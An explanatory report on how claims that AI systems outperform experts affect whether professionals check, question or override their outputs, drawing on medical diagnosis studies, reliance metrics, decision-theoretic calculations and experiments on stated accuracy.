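# How Claims of Superhuman Benchmark Performance Affect Whether Professionals Contest AI Outputs

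## What is a superhuman claim, and what does it mean to contest an output?

A superhuman claim is a statement that an AI system outperforms people, usually experts, on some task or test. Researchers, companies and news outlets have made such claims about chess, reading comprehension and, more recently, medical diagnosis. When a doctor or lawyer uses such a system but makes the final decision, the claim is part of what they know when an output looks wrong. It could lead them to accept an error they would otherwise have caught, or keep them from wrongly overruling a correct output. Few experiments have shown working professionals a superhuman claim and recorded what they did next, so much of what we can conclude about its effect is inferred from related research.

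An emergency physician who has read Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) might disagree with the hospital's language model, which proposes diagnoses from patients' notes. For example, the model might rank pneumonia first for a breathless patient at triage when the physician suspects a blood clot in the lung. How much weight the physician should give the news story in that disagreement depends on what the researchers measured.

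*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's language model o1 with two attending (fully qualified) physicians on 76 emergency cases from a Boston hospital. Two other attending physicians graded the lists of possible diagnoses without knowing which came from the model. With only the information available at triage, the model named the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. By the time of admission to a ward or intensive care, the model's figure was 81.6% and the physicians' were 78.9% and 69.7%. The model's lead over the better physician at admission was two patients.

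So the headline was accurate. But the model also missed at triage in 25 of the 76 cases, and the averages are equally consistent with the better physician having been right in all of those 25 or in none. The physician with the breathless patient has to settle a disagreement about one person, and an average over 76 cases is not enough on its own to settle it.

### Benchmarks and human baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems with one another or with people. One of the oldest in medicine is a series of difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which researchers have used to test diagnostic programs since the 1950s. Brodeur and colleagues ran 143 of them through o1-preview, an early version of the same model. The score for the same set of answers depended on the scoring rule. The correct diagnosis came first on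 the model's list in 52% of cases and appeared somewhere on the list in 78.3%. Also counting a very close or potentially helpful diagnosis raises the figure to 97.9%.

The human baseline is the score of the people a system is compared with. It depends on who they were and what tools and time they had. Baselines for language tests have often been measured loosely. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tasks on which the best systems had outscored people. On most of the tasks, the people had answered a small sample of the questions (in the worst case 3% of the test), while the systems had answered all of them. For one task, the human baseline came from crowdworkers earning $3.60 an hour. Reports often omit such details. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmark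 reports, mostly on answering questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human baseline, and only one of the other 49 stated a time limit for the people.

A comparison can also be unfair to the machine. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) points out that a program that beats the champion at a board game has clearly surpassed people, but in many other tasks the answer key consists of human judgments. If the people who wrote the key made a mistake, a system that gives the right answer is marked wrong. Even expert graders disagree with each other. The two physicians who scored the emergency cases gave the same score 54% of the time.

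### Four claims in one word

"Superhuman" often just means that a system scored higher than the average professional who took the test. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposes a scale that rates a system matching the median skilled adult as only "Competent" and one at the 90th percentile as "Expert". The percentiles refer to people who have the relevant skill, so a system for reading scans would have to be compared with people who can read scans.

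A much stronger claim is that the system beats even the best humans. The DeepMind scale reserves "Superhuman" for systems that outperform every human, and *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces its examples, including the game-playing programs AlphaZero and Stockfish. A specialist can accept that a system beats the average doctor and still expect to outperform it in their own specialty, but not if it beats the best specialist. The emergency study had a baseline of two physicians, too few to show where the model would rank among emergency doctors generally.

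"Superhuman" can also mean "better on this test". The Boston team first posted its work as *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024), and reported "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment". The results were less consistent. On six long-studied diagnostic cases, the model's median score was 97%, against 74% for physicians with conventional resources such as internet search, but the estimated difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). On "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the ones a doctor must not overlook, the model did not do significantly better than physicians. On five cases about managing patients, the model scored 89% against 34% in the later version of the paper, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The team dropped "superhuman" from the title and abstract when *Science* published the study in April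 2026.

Last, people may take "superhuman" to mean that the system does better in daily work. Adam Rodman, who co-wrote the study, told Michigan Public that the model "works for making diagnoses in the real world". Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of machine learning at the University of Surrey, objected in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was a blinded second opinion, with no real-time decisions and no patient to manage. Both are right, because the records were real and messy but the work was still a written exercise. Brodeur and colleagues call the emergency experiment a proof of concept, since emergency decisions often depend more on who needs care first and where to send them than on the exact diagnosis.

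A system's capability framing is whatever users hear about its ability before or while they use it. A superhuman claim is one kind. Another is a stated accuracy, which is a figure such as "90% correct", whether or not it is true. The physician at triage would most like to know the system's local accuracy, meaning how often it is right on the cases that this physician handles. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted in the same Science Media Centre collection that the Boston study did not analyze whether the model's errors cluster among elderly patients, non-English speakers or people with unusual symptoms. At a hospital with many such patients, the system's local accuracy could be well below 67%, or above it.

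### What counts as contesting

To contest an output is to check, question, override or escalate it instead of accepting it as it stands. The physician could order a scan to look for a clot (checking), ask which findings point to pneumonia (questioning), treat for a clot anyway (overriding), or call a senior colleague (escalating). Overrides, in which the professional's own decision replaces the system's output, are the easiest of the four to count. But counting only overrides would miss a physician who contests the output by ordering the scan, finds no clot and then accepts the pneumonia diagnosis.

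Many researchers have instead asked people how much they trust a system. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, explain that this is a poor substitute for measuring reliance, because trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour. Someone may distrust a bank adviser and still follow the advice because it is the best option available, or trust the adviser in general and reject one particular suggestion. The two are loosely related. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who rated their own reliance higher followed the AI's advice more often, but the ratings accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

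Group averages also can't show what any doctor did on seeing a particular output. In the patient-management cases, physicians with access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, scored 41%, about the same as GPT-4 alone at 42%. Xing pointed to these scores and suggested that the doctors may have deferred to the model unconsciously, which is possible. But on the six diagnostic cases, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, while physicians scored 76% with access to it and 74% without. There the doctors seem to have made little use of a better answer.

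Counting how often people agree with a system, or switch to its answer, records their behaviour but not whether the answer was right. Agreement also does not always mean reliance, since a radiologist who had already reached the same correct reading has not relied on the system. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues applied a range of measures to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions. Agreement between clinicians and systems reached 81%, yet the systems' effect on the quality of decisions varied considerably between settings.

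### Errors in both directions

Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance means rejecting correct ones. Both terms describe results, and psychologists have separate names for the habits that may produce them.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of searching for evidence oneself. A physician who skips the scan because the model has already answered shows automation bias, whether or not the model was right. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer human judgment to an algorithm that performs as well or better. The term originally described a narrower finding by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in 2015, recounted in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019). People who had seen an algorithm make a mistake became less willing to choose it, even over a less accurate human forecaster. Participants who had not seen it make a mistake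 chose the algorithm more often than the human.

Logg and colleagues found the opposite of algorithm aversion among lay people. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, then received advice of 163 pounds, attributed either to an algorithm or to other people. They moved 45% of the way towards the advice when it was attributed to an algorithm, and 30% when it was attributed to other people. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. We therefore can't assume that professionals typically err by deferring too much.

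### One hundred cases

Suppose a system is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, and a professional overrides 8 of its outputs, 5 of which were wrong. The override rate is 8%. The professional accepts half of the system's errors and rejects 3 of its 90 correct outputs.

The override rate alone is a poor measure of how well a professional catches errors. If 10 of 100 outputs are wrong, a professional who overrides eight of the wrong outputs and one who overrides eight correct outputs both have a rate of 8%, but the first misses two errors and the second misses all ten. The rate does set a minimum for missed errors, because eight overrides can catch at most eight of the ten.

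To learn more, researchers ask people for an answer before they see the system's output and for a final answer afterwards. Schemmer and colleagues built two measures on this:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was correct, the share in which the person switched to the correct advice.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the first answer was correct and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the correct answer.

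Both leave out cases where the first answer and the advice agree, because no one can tell in those cases whether the professional relied on the advice. Here is one way the professional's 100 cases could break down.

| First answer | System's output | Final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 78 |
| Wrong | Right | Right (switched) | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong (kept) | 3 |
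| Right | Wrong | Right (kept) | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong (switched) | 1 |
| Wrong, same answer as the system | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |

Relative AI reliance is 9 out of 12, or 75%, and relative self-reliance is 5 out of 6, or 83%. Together, the professional and the system are right 92 times, whereas alone the professional would have been right 84 times and the system 90. The professional still accepts half of the system's errors, but in four of those five cases the professional had made the same mistake and so had no disagreement to act on. In the fifth, the professional gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

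Someone who has heard that a system beats doctors may stop working out their own answer, but these measures can't detect that because they require participants to give a first answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Twenty used this kind of multi-step procedure, and 20 used lay people or crowdworkers, so there is less evidence on professionals than the number of studies suggests.

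Judging reliance by results has a deeper problem, which is that a professional can score badly even when following the best available policy. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the system when the two disagree. In the table, the professional and the system disagree 18 times, and the professional follows the system in 10 of those cases, or 56%. If the professional could not tell good advice from bad in those 18 cases, the best policy on average would be to follow the system every time. That would give 90 right answers, but all ten of the system's errors would pass and relative self-reliance would be zero. Guo and colleagues therefore compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information, and they account for the consequences of each mistake.

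Unwarranted deference means contesting an output less than the system's local accuracy and the stakes justify. It is a fault in the decision, whatever the outcome. If the risk of a clot called for a scan and the physician skipped it because the model "beats doctors", the deference was unwarranted even if the patient turns out to have pneumonia.

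## When should a professional contest a system that is better on average?

A system can be more accurate than a professional overall and still be wrong in many of their disagreements. In a simplified version of the earlier triage example, the physician and the system each judge only whether the patient has a clot. If the physician's answer is yes and the system's is no, exactly one of them is right.

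Let h be the professional's accuracy and a the system's, both on the same kind of case. Suppose for now that their errors are independent, meaning that the physician does no worse on the cases the system gets wrong than on the rest. The professional is right and the system wrong with probability h(1 − a). The reverse has probability a(1 − h). When they disagree, the chance that the professional is right is therefore

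h(1 − a) / [h(1 − a) + a(1 − h)].

For a physician who is right 75% of the time, 10,000 patients would work out like this.

| System's accuracy | Only the physician is right | Only the system is right | Physician's chance of being right in a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2,250 | 1,750 | 56% |
| 75% | 1,875 | 1,875 | 50% |
| 90% | 750 | 2,250 | 25% |
| 97% | 225 | 2,425 | 8.5% |

When the system and the physician are equally accurate (a = h), each is equally likely to be right in a disagreement. Suppose the system's true accuracy is 90%, but the hospital has quoted 97% from a published test. The physician is right in a quarter of the disagreements but expects to be right in only about one in twelve. If the system's local accuracy is only 70%, the physician is more likely to be right when they disagree.

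A system's accuracy on one kind of task can be far below its average. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four language models on six kinds of document work from financial services. One model got 92.7% of items right overall but only 31.9% on reconciliation, which meant checking whether an account's closing balance matched its transactions and, if not, calculating the difference.

The physician also needs a realistic estimate of their own accuracy, h. A physician who is right 75% of the time but believes the figure is 92% would expect to be right in 56% of disagreements with a system that is 90% accurate, and would override it far too often.

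The formula does well on at least one set of real judgments. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compares a group of fine-tuned language models with a majority of senior experts on 89 items. The models were right on 63% and the experts on 42%. Exactly one side was right on 45 items. The experts were right on 13 of those, or 29%, close to the 30% that the formula predicts.

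A low chance of being right can still justify an override if one mistake is much worse than the other. If missing a clot does more than three times as much harm as treating a patient who has none, the physician should treat even with a 25% chance of being right. At 8.5%, missing a clot would have to do about eleven times as much harm.

### Shared errors and private information

Errors are often not independent. Some clots look so much like pneumonia that both the physician and the system miss them. Suppose the physician is 75% accurate and the system 90%, but both are wrong on 750 of the 10,000 patients instead of the 250 that independence implies. The physician alone is then right on 250 patients and the system alone on 1,750, so the physician's chance of being right in a disagreement drops from 25% to 12.5%. The difference between the two patient counts is always 1,500, because it depends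 only on the difference in accuracy. The more accurate side is therefore still more likely to be right in a disagreement, and the threshold remains a = h, but shared errors lower the less accurate side's chance of being right. Disagreements also don't reveal the mistakes on the 750 patients both get wrong.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), panels of three people were right on 62.5% of items and the language model Sonnet on 65.3%. If their errors had been independent, the people would have been right and Sonnet wrong on about 22% of items, but their errors overlapped, and the actual figure was 12.7%. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that forecasting errors overlap too, and that prompting the models to reason differently from people mostly failed to change this.

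People can still add something when their errors only partly overlap with a model's. In the safety study, people's errors correlated less with a model's (0.41) than two models' errors did with each other (0.60). Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses in which groups combining people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of either alone, because people and AI systems made different errors. But that result comes from pooling several opinions, which is safer than letting one physician overrule one system.

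The physician is more likely to be right when they have information that the system lacks. Suppose the patient has a swollen calf that nobody has entered in the notes, and that this sign is five times as likely with a clot as without one. If the system is 90% accurate, the swollen calf raises the chance that the physician is right from 25% to 63%. If the physician believes the system is 97% accurate, the same sign raises it from 8.5% to only 32%. An inflated accuracy figure can therefore lead a careful physician to discount evidence that should have changed the decision.

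This works only if the calf finding is new evidence. If it was in the notes, the system has probably used it already, and the physician would be counting it twice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this mistake correlation neglect, and experiments have found it in radiologists. In their model, people who make the mistake still gain from AI advice when they and the system use mostly different information. With moderate overlap, they do worse with a weak system than alone. With high overlap, assistance is never the best arrangement, and the person should decide alone until the system is good enough to decide alone.

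### When a check is worth its cost

If both mistakes cost the same, an override needs a better than even chance of being right. A check needs much less. It pays when

error rate × loss from an error × chance that the check finds it > cost of the check.

In *AI-Augmented Research*, Kuhle (2026) derives a rule of this kind for readers who can ignore, verify or trust a research paper. Verifying gives a different result from trusting only when the paper contains an error and the reader finds it. The product on the left is what the reader can expect to save by verifying.

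For example, a lawyer might use a system that reports whether contracts contain a particular clause. Checking a contract takes 10 minutes and catches half of the system's errors, and each missed error causes 400 minutes of work later. If the true error rate is 10%, a check saves an average of 20 minutes of later work, so it is worth doing. But a lawyer who believes a claimed error rate of 3% would expect a check to save only 6 minutes, and would reasonably skip it. Over 100 contracts, skipping the checks saves 1,000 minutes but adds an expected 2,000 minutes of repairs.

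In this example, checking becomes worthwhile at an error rate of 5%. If the lawyer stood to lose 4,000 minutes to an error instead of 400, that threshold would fall to 0.5%, and checking would be worthwhile whichever error rate is correct. A claimed error rate of 3% changes the lawyer's decision only when the stakes are moderate, which here means a loss of between 200 and about 670 minutes per error. When a clot could be fatal, a doctor has good reason to order a scan even if the 3% figure is accurate.

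Once a professional has an independent opinion, the relevant error rate also depends on whether the system agrees with it, so the average is the wrong figure to use. If the lawyer is right 75% of the time and errors are independent, a 90% system is wrong in 25% of their disagreements (they disagree in 30% of all cases, and the system is wrong in 7.5%) but in only 3.6% of the cases where they agree. Even a lawyer who believed the 97% claim would expect the system to be wrong in 8.5% of disagreements, which is above the 5% threshold, and would check. A lawyer who had not formed an opinion would have only the claimed 3% average error rate to go on, which is below the threshold. Working out an answer first takes time, but it gives some protection against an inflated claim.

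A system can also reduce the checking needed by indicating where it is likely to be wrong. In Ahuja's tests, a reviewer had to check all the output of tools that stated no confidence, because the reviewer had no basis for skipping any of it. When the tools had to cite their sources and state a confidence for each item, the share to review fell to 49%, and the errors left after review stayed within a 1% limit in 17 of 20 configurations. These tools were slightly less accurate than the plain ones (94.8% against 96.2%), but for a reviewer, knowing where to look outweighed the lost accuracy. On summaries of real filings, though, stated confidence was almost useless for telling correct output from incorrect.

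A system's record hardly matters when its output can be checked directly. If it writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a separate program can check every step, though people still have to make sure that the theorem is the one they wanted. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a framework for checking AI-produced research, reserves the word "proved" for general proofs and exact certificates, and has a person state the claims before the run. A diagnosis cannot be checked this way, so the system's record matters more.

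### Telling good advice from bad

A physician might follow the 90% system in three quarters of their disagreements because it is right that often, but choose the cases more or less at random. The physician would then be right in about 1,875 of the 3,000 disagreements in the table. Always following the system would give 2,250, and always knowing which side was right would give 3,000. Deferring at the right overall rate is of little use unless the physician has some ability to tell which cases to defer on.

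In 1989, Lehner, Mullin and Cohen made this argument about computer programs that advise decision-makers, in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* They imagined an aid that is right 70% of the time and a user who is right 60% of the time without it. The user considers each piece of advice and accepts half, but can't tell good advice from bad. After rejecting advice, the user has less time left and gets only 40% of those problems right. Overall accuracy is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%, which is lower than if the user always followed the aid or never looked at it.

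Part of that loss comes from the assumption about time. If users were still 60% accurate after rejecting advice, they would score 65% overall, better than working alone but worse than always accepting the advice. Being able to tell good advice from bad helps, but users need considerable skill at it to beat the aid. With the original time penalty, a user who accepts 70% of the good advice and 30% of the bad scores 66%, still below the aid's 70%, while one who accepts 90% of the good and 10% of the bad scores 77%.

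A user who has information the aid lacks, like the swollen calf, can sometimes judge a stronger aid's answers before working on the problem. Lehner and colleagues thought it implausible that a weaker problem-solver could do this. They also showed that users can do well by knowing their own limits. A user who can predict their own success 70% of the time, and who turns to the aid only when expecting to fail, reaches 74%. They recommended teaching users where an aid goes wrong, and added that developers were unlikely to advertise those weaknesses.

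Experiments since then suggest that people often lack this ability when the system is the stronger party. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger of the two, and 0.46 better than people alone when people were stronger.

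One experiment in the collection shows both patterns. Participants trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with advice from an AI, which was right 73% of the time by itself. Because each answer was a yes or no, that four-point gap means participants rejected four more correct answers than wrong ones per 100 reviews. When the same researchers used pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the advice.

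The pattern has held for newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same three researchers used AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. The 0.35 figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. Results varied widely in both analyses, and neither isolates the effect of telling people that a system is superhuman. Both are still good evidence that overriding a better system often lowers accuracy. But average accuracy counts every mistake equally, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that a person may be worth including if they prevent rare, very serious errors.

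Most of the earlier experiments also gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers during the task. When the AI explained its advice but participants got no such feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although that estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so the difference could have other causes.

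Whether people can reply to the AI may also matter. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalyzed data on 1,621 people who received AI advice but could not reply to it. On every item the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it. In a second dataset, 667 people could converse with a language model, and they improved on their own scores even on questions the model could not solve alone. A physician might gain as much from questioning an AI's diagnosis, which costs less than a scan. This is a reasonable guess, but still a guess, because that dataset's questions were multiple choice and covered math, physics and moral reasoning.

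Bail judges in a large American city see an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant and can override it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. The judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, and nearly 70% of judges would have done better by overriding at random.

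Yet 10% of the judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not have identified them from their override rates. They seem to have done better because of how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the other judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The other judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing that another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

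### When deference is unwarranted

These calculations let us define unwarranted deference more exactly. It occurs when a professional neither checks nor overrides a system's answer, even though the system's local error rate and the stakes made either step worthwhile. A physician who accepts a 90% accurate system's answer after seeing an ordinary patient may be deferring properly, but one who ignores the swollen calf is not.

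The lawyer who believed the 3% claim reasoned soundly but also deferred without warrant, because the figure was wrong. A correct local figure would fix that problem, but it would do much less for a professional who defers at about the right rate but in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues separately measure the loss from following a system too much or too little and the loss from failing to tell when to follow it. Reducing the second loss calls for feedback on past cases or some indication of where the system is weak.

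Professionals can defer when they shouldn't even if they know the true error rate. Suppose that of the 400 minutes lost to an error, the lawyer loses 100 and the firm loses the other 300. At a 10% error rate, a 10-minute check saves the lawyer 5 minutes on average and the firm another 15. A lawyer who considers only their own time will skip it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows that even unbiased workers can delegate too much in this way, and that a small difference in their ability to spot errors can determine whether they check carefully or not at all. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's model of effort, in which people become less attentive as a system improves, raises a similar concern.

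By the same standard, professionals can also contest too much. If the error rate is 3% but the lawyer distrusts the system and assumes 10%, the lawyer will spend 1,000 minutes checking 100 contracts and save 600. A needless check only wastes time, but overriding the system can replace a right answer with a wrong one, as most of the bail judges' overrides seem to have done.

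## Does stating high performance make people follow a system more?

Researchers have tested this by giving people the same system with different descriptions. People generally followed the system more when the description was more flattering, though the size of the effect varied a lot, and it shrank once they saw how often the system was right. Nearly all the participants were online workers or students, and they did tasks such as spotting fake reviews or predicting whether two people would want a second date. Most of the descriptions gave an accuracy figure without comparing the system with experts. We therefore have to infer how a claim of superhuman performance would affect physicians or lawyers.

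### True and false accuracy figures

Lai and Tan (2019) found a large effect in an early experiment, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to judge whether reviews of Chicago hotels were genuine or invented. Each worker judged 20 reviews, and each version of the experiment had 80 workers. A simple machine-learning program classified 87% of the same reviews correctly.

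Workers with no help scored 51.1%, about as well as flipping a coin. Those who saw the program's verdict on each review scored 61.9%. Those who were also told that the program was 87% accurate scored 74.6%.

So a true statement of high performance made people considerably more accurate. We can estimate how much more they followed the program. Someone who follows a share t of the verdicts, without being able to tell right ones from wrong ones, will score

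0.87t + 0.13(1 − t).

A score of 61.9% then corresponds to following about 66% of the program's verdicts, and 74.6% corresponds to following about 83%. Workers would have scored 87% by following every verdict, so even those who knew the program's accuracy rejected too many correct ones.

Raees and Papangelis point out that people can score better by accepting every output of an accurate system. But the 87% figure doesn't seem to have made Lai and Tan's workers accept verdicts blindly, since those who saw it still followed correct verdicts significantly more often than wrong ones.

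Lai and Tan then told other workers that the same program was 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. Workers who saw the 50% figure still followed the program more than workers who saw no figure, and only a little less than those who saw 87%. Anyone who believed the 50% figure should have ignored the program, because being right half the time on a yes-or-no question is no better than guessing. When Lai and Tan added that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times", workers followed the program about 10% less, and no longer significantly more than workers who saw no figure.

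Lai and Tan suggest that such a poor figure could encourage people because they struggle to interpret numbers. Another of their results is consistent with this. Some workers saw the verdict with highlighted words from the review, which looked like an explanation. They followed the program more than workers who saw only the verdict, even when the highlighted words were chosen at random. Workers followed 73.4% of the verdicts with random highlighting and 78.7% when the highlighting showed words that influenced the verdict. An accuracy figure may similarly make a verdict look better supported, whatever the number is.

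The "5 out of 10" wording might therefore help people understand a figure. But Lai and Tan tested it only with 50% and 60%, so we don't know whether "9 out of 10" would change how people respond to a high figure.

### When people see the system's results

Lai and Tan's workers never learned how well the program was doing. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), participants saw a model's results partway through. In the first of three experiments, 1,994 Mechanical Turk workers read about people at speed-dating events and predicted whether each would want to see their date again. For each of 40 cases, a worker made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and could then change their answer.

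Some workers saw no accuracy figure, while others read that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of earlier cases. These figures were true because Yin and colleagues had built four models with those accuracies. All four models made the same predictions on the 40 cases that workers saw, so differences in how often workers followed the predictions came from the stated figure.

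Yin and colleagues measured how often workers switched to the model's answer, rather than overriding it, when the two disagreed. Workers who read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate generally switched more often than those who read that it was 60% or 70% accurate, or who saw no accuracy figure. Stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in switching.

Workers who read a stated accuracy of 60% or 70% did not switch to the model's answer significantly more than those who saw no figure. This is hard to reconcile with Lai and Tan's result, where even a stated accuracy of 50% encouraged people to follow the model. One possible reason is that Yin and colleagues asked for a first answer before showing the model's, while Lai and Tan showed the model's answer straight away. People who have already committed to an answer may pay closer attention to whether a figure justifies giving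 it up. These experiments did not test this explanation directly, but it would fit the earlier point that working out an answer first gives a professional some protection.

After 20 cases, workers saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80%. The stated figure still affected switching over the next 20 cases, but it now accounted for only 1.4% of the variation.

Workers in every group also agreed with the model more often after seeing the scores, including those who had read that it was 95% accurate and then saw that it had scored well below that. Yin and colleagues think workers were comparing the model's score with their own, and only 68 of the 1,994 had done at least as well as the model.

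Two further experiments varied the accuracy that workers saw at the halfway point.

| Workers | Stated accuracy | Accuracy workers then saw | Did the stated figure still affect switching? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 | None, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% | Yes, but less than before |
| 757 | 60% or 90% | 55% | No significant effect |
| 757 (same experiment) | 60% or 90% | 100% | Yes |
| 1,042 | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | Yes, at all three levels |

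The results for an observed accuracy of 55% conflict. Yin and colleagues suspect that the stated accuracies in the second experiment, 60% and 90%, were too close together to reveal an effect. If so, seeing a system do badly greatly weakens the influence of a high stated accuracy but may not remove it.

In the third experiment, all workers saw the same predictions in the second half. Those who had seen the model do well in the first half followed it more, whatever its stated accuracy. So 20 cases were enough to change people's behaviour, which is useful when the stated figure is wrong. But such a small sample can also mislead. A system that is 80% accurate will get 14 or fewer right out of 20 about one time in five, and a user who sees this might start overriding a system that is more accurate than they are.

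Yin and colleagues also offered half the workers in the first experiment 10 cents for each correct answer. The bonus could more than triple their $1.50 base pay, but it made no significant difference to how often they followed the model. Yin and colleagues caution that much higher stakes, such as a doctor's life-or-death decisions, might still matter.

*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) used the same dating task to compare an overall accuracy figure with a confidence score for each prediction. Workers who saw higher confidence scores believed more strongly that the model was right, but they did not reliably follow it more. The stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed both changed how often they followed it. The experiment compared models that were generally more or less confident, so it doesn't show how well people can use confidence scores to pick out the predictions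 most likely to be wrong.

### When no one tells people who was right

The workers in Yin and colleagues' study saw the model's accuracy on a screen. Learning a system's accuracy only by using it is much harder. In Jones, Wong and colleagues' *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people answered questions about science, logic and probability and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then tested whether it could persuade people in the fifth.

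When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they sided 67% of the time with a chatbot that had always been right and 21% of the time with one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the always-right chatbot persuaded people 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%. Jones and colleagues conclude that, without feedback, a chatbot's record did not affect how persuasive it was.

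Many professionals wait a long time for feedback or never get it. A physician who sends a patient home may not hear that another hospital later found a clot. In such work, a stated accuracy could influence people for much longer than it did in the dating experiments, because they lack results to check it against. This is an inference, since Jones and colleagues did not tell people how accurate the chatbot was. They write that no study of persuasion by language models had systematically varied this.

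Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, did not find the resistance to an AI's answer that we might expect from people already confident in their own. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the way the AI arrives at its recommendations.) They asked 377 US residents to estimate the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21. Participants then saw whether an AI thought the person was more likely over or under 21, and could revise their estimate. About half had read how the AI was trained and how accurate it was, and the rest had neither piece of information.

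Participants moved their estimates towards the AI's recommendation by an average of 7 percentage points. They moved furthest when the AI contradicted something they had been almost sure of, and hardly at all when it confirmed it. Both patterns appeared whether or not participants knew how accurate the AI was. This suggests that telling people a system's accuracy won't stop them from losing a lot of confidence when it disagrees with them, though the information may still have affected how far they moved.

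### Better than whom?

A superhuman claim describes the people a system is compared with as well as the system. Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, tested how much the description of each matters. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to estimate quantities such as the length of a red line, or how many of 100 people would find one painting more creative than another. The workers then received advice from an algorithm or a person and could change their answers.

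Hou and Jung made up the advice by moving each worker's first answer up or down by 6 to 9 points, so the algorithm's advice was no better or worse than the person's. They then measured how far workers shifted their answers towards the advice.

In the first experiment, the advisers were an AI with an impressive name (one was "Galaxy II Artificial Intelligence System") and another Mechanical Turk worker. Hou and Jung described both as having scored higher than most participants in an earlier experiment. Workers moved 57% of the way towards the AI's advice and 45% of the way towards the person's. In the second experiment, Hou and Jung replaced the AI with an algorithm that combined several workers' answers, and the person with a group of experts with years of experience. Workers moved 45% of the way towards the algorithm's advice and 58% of the way towards the experts'.

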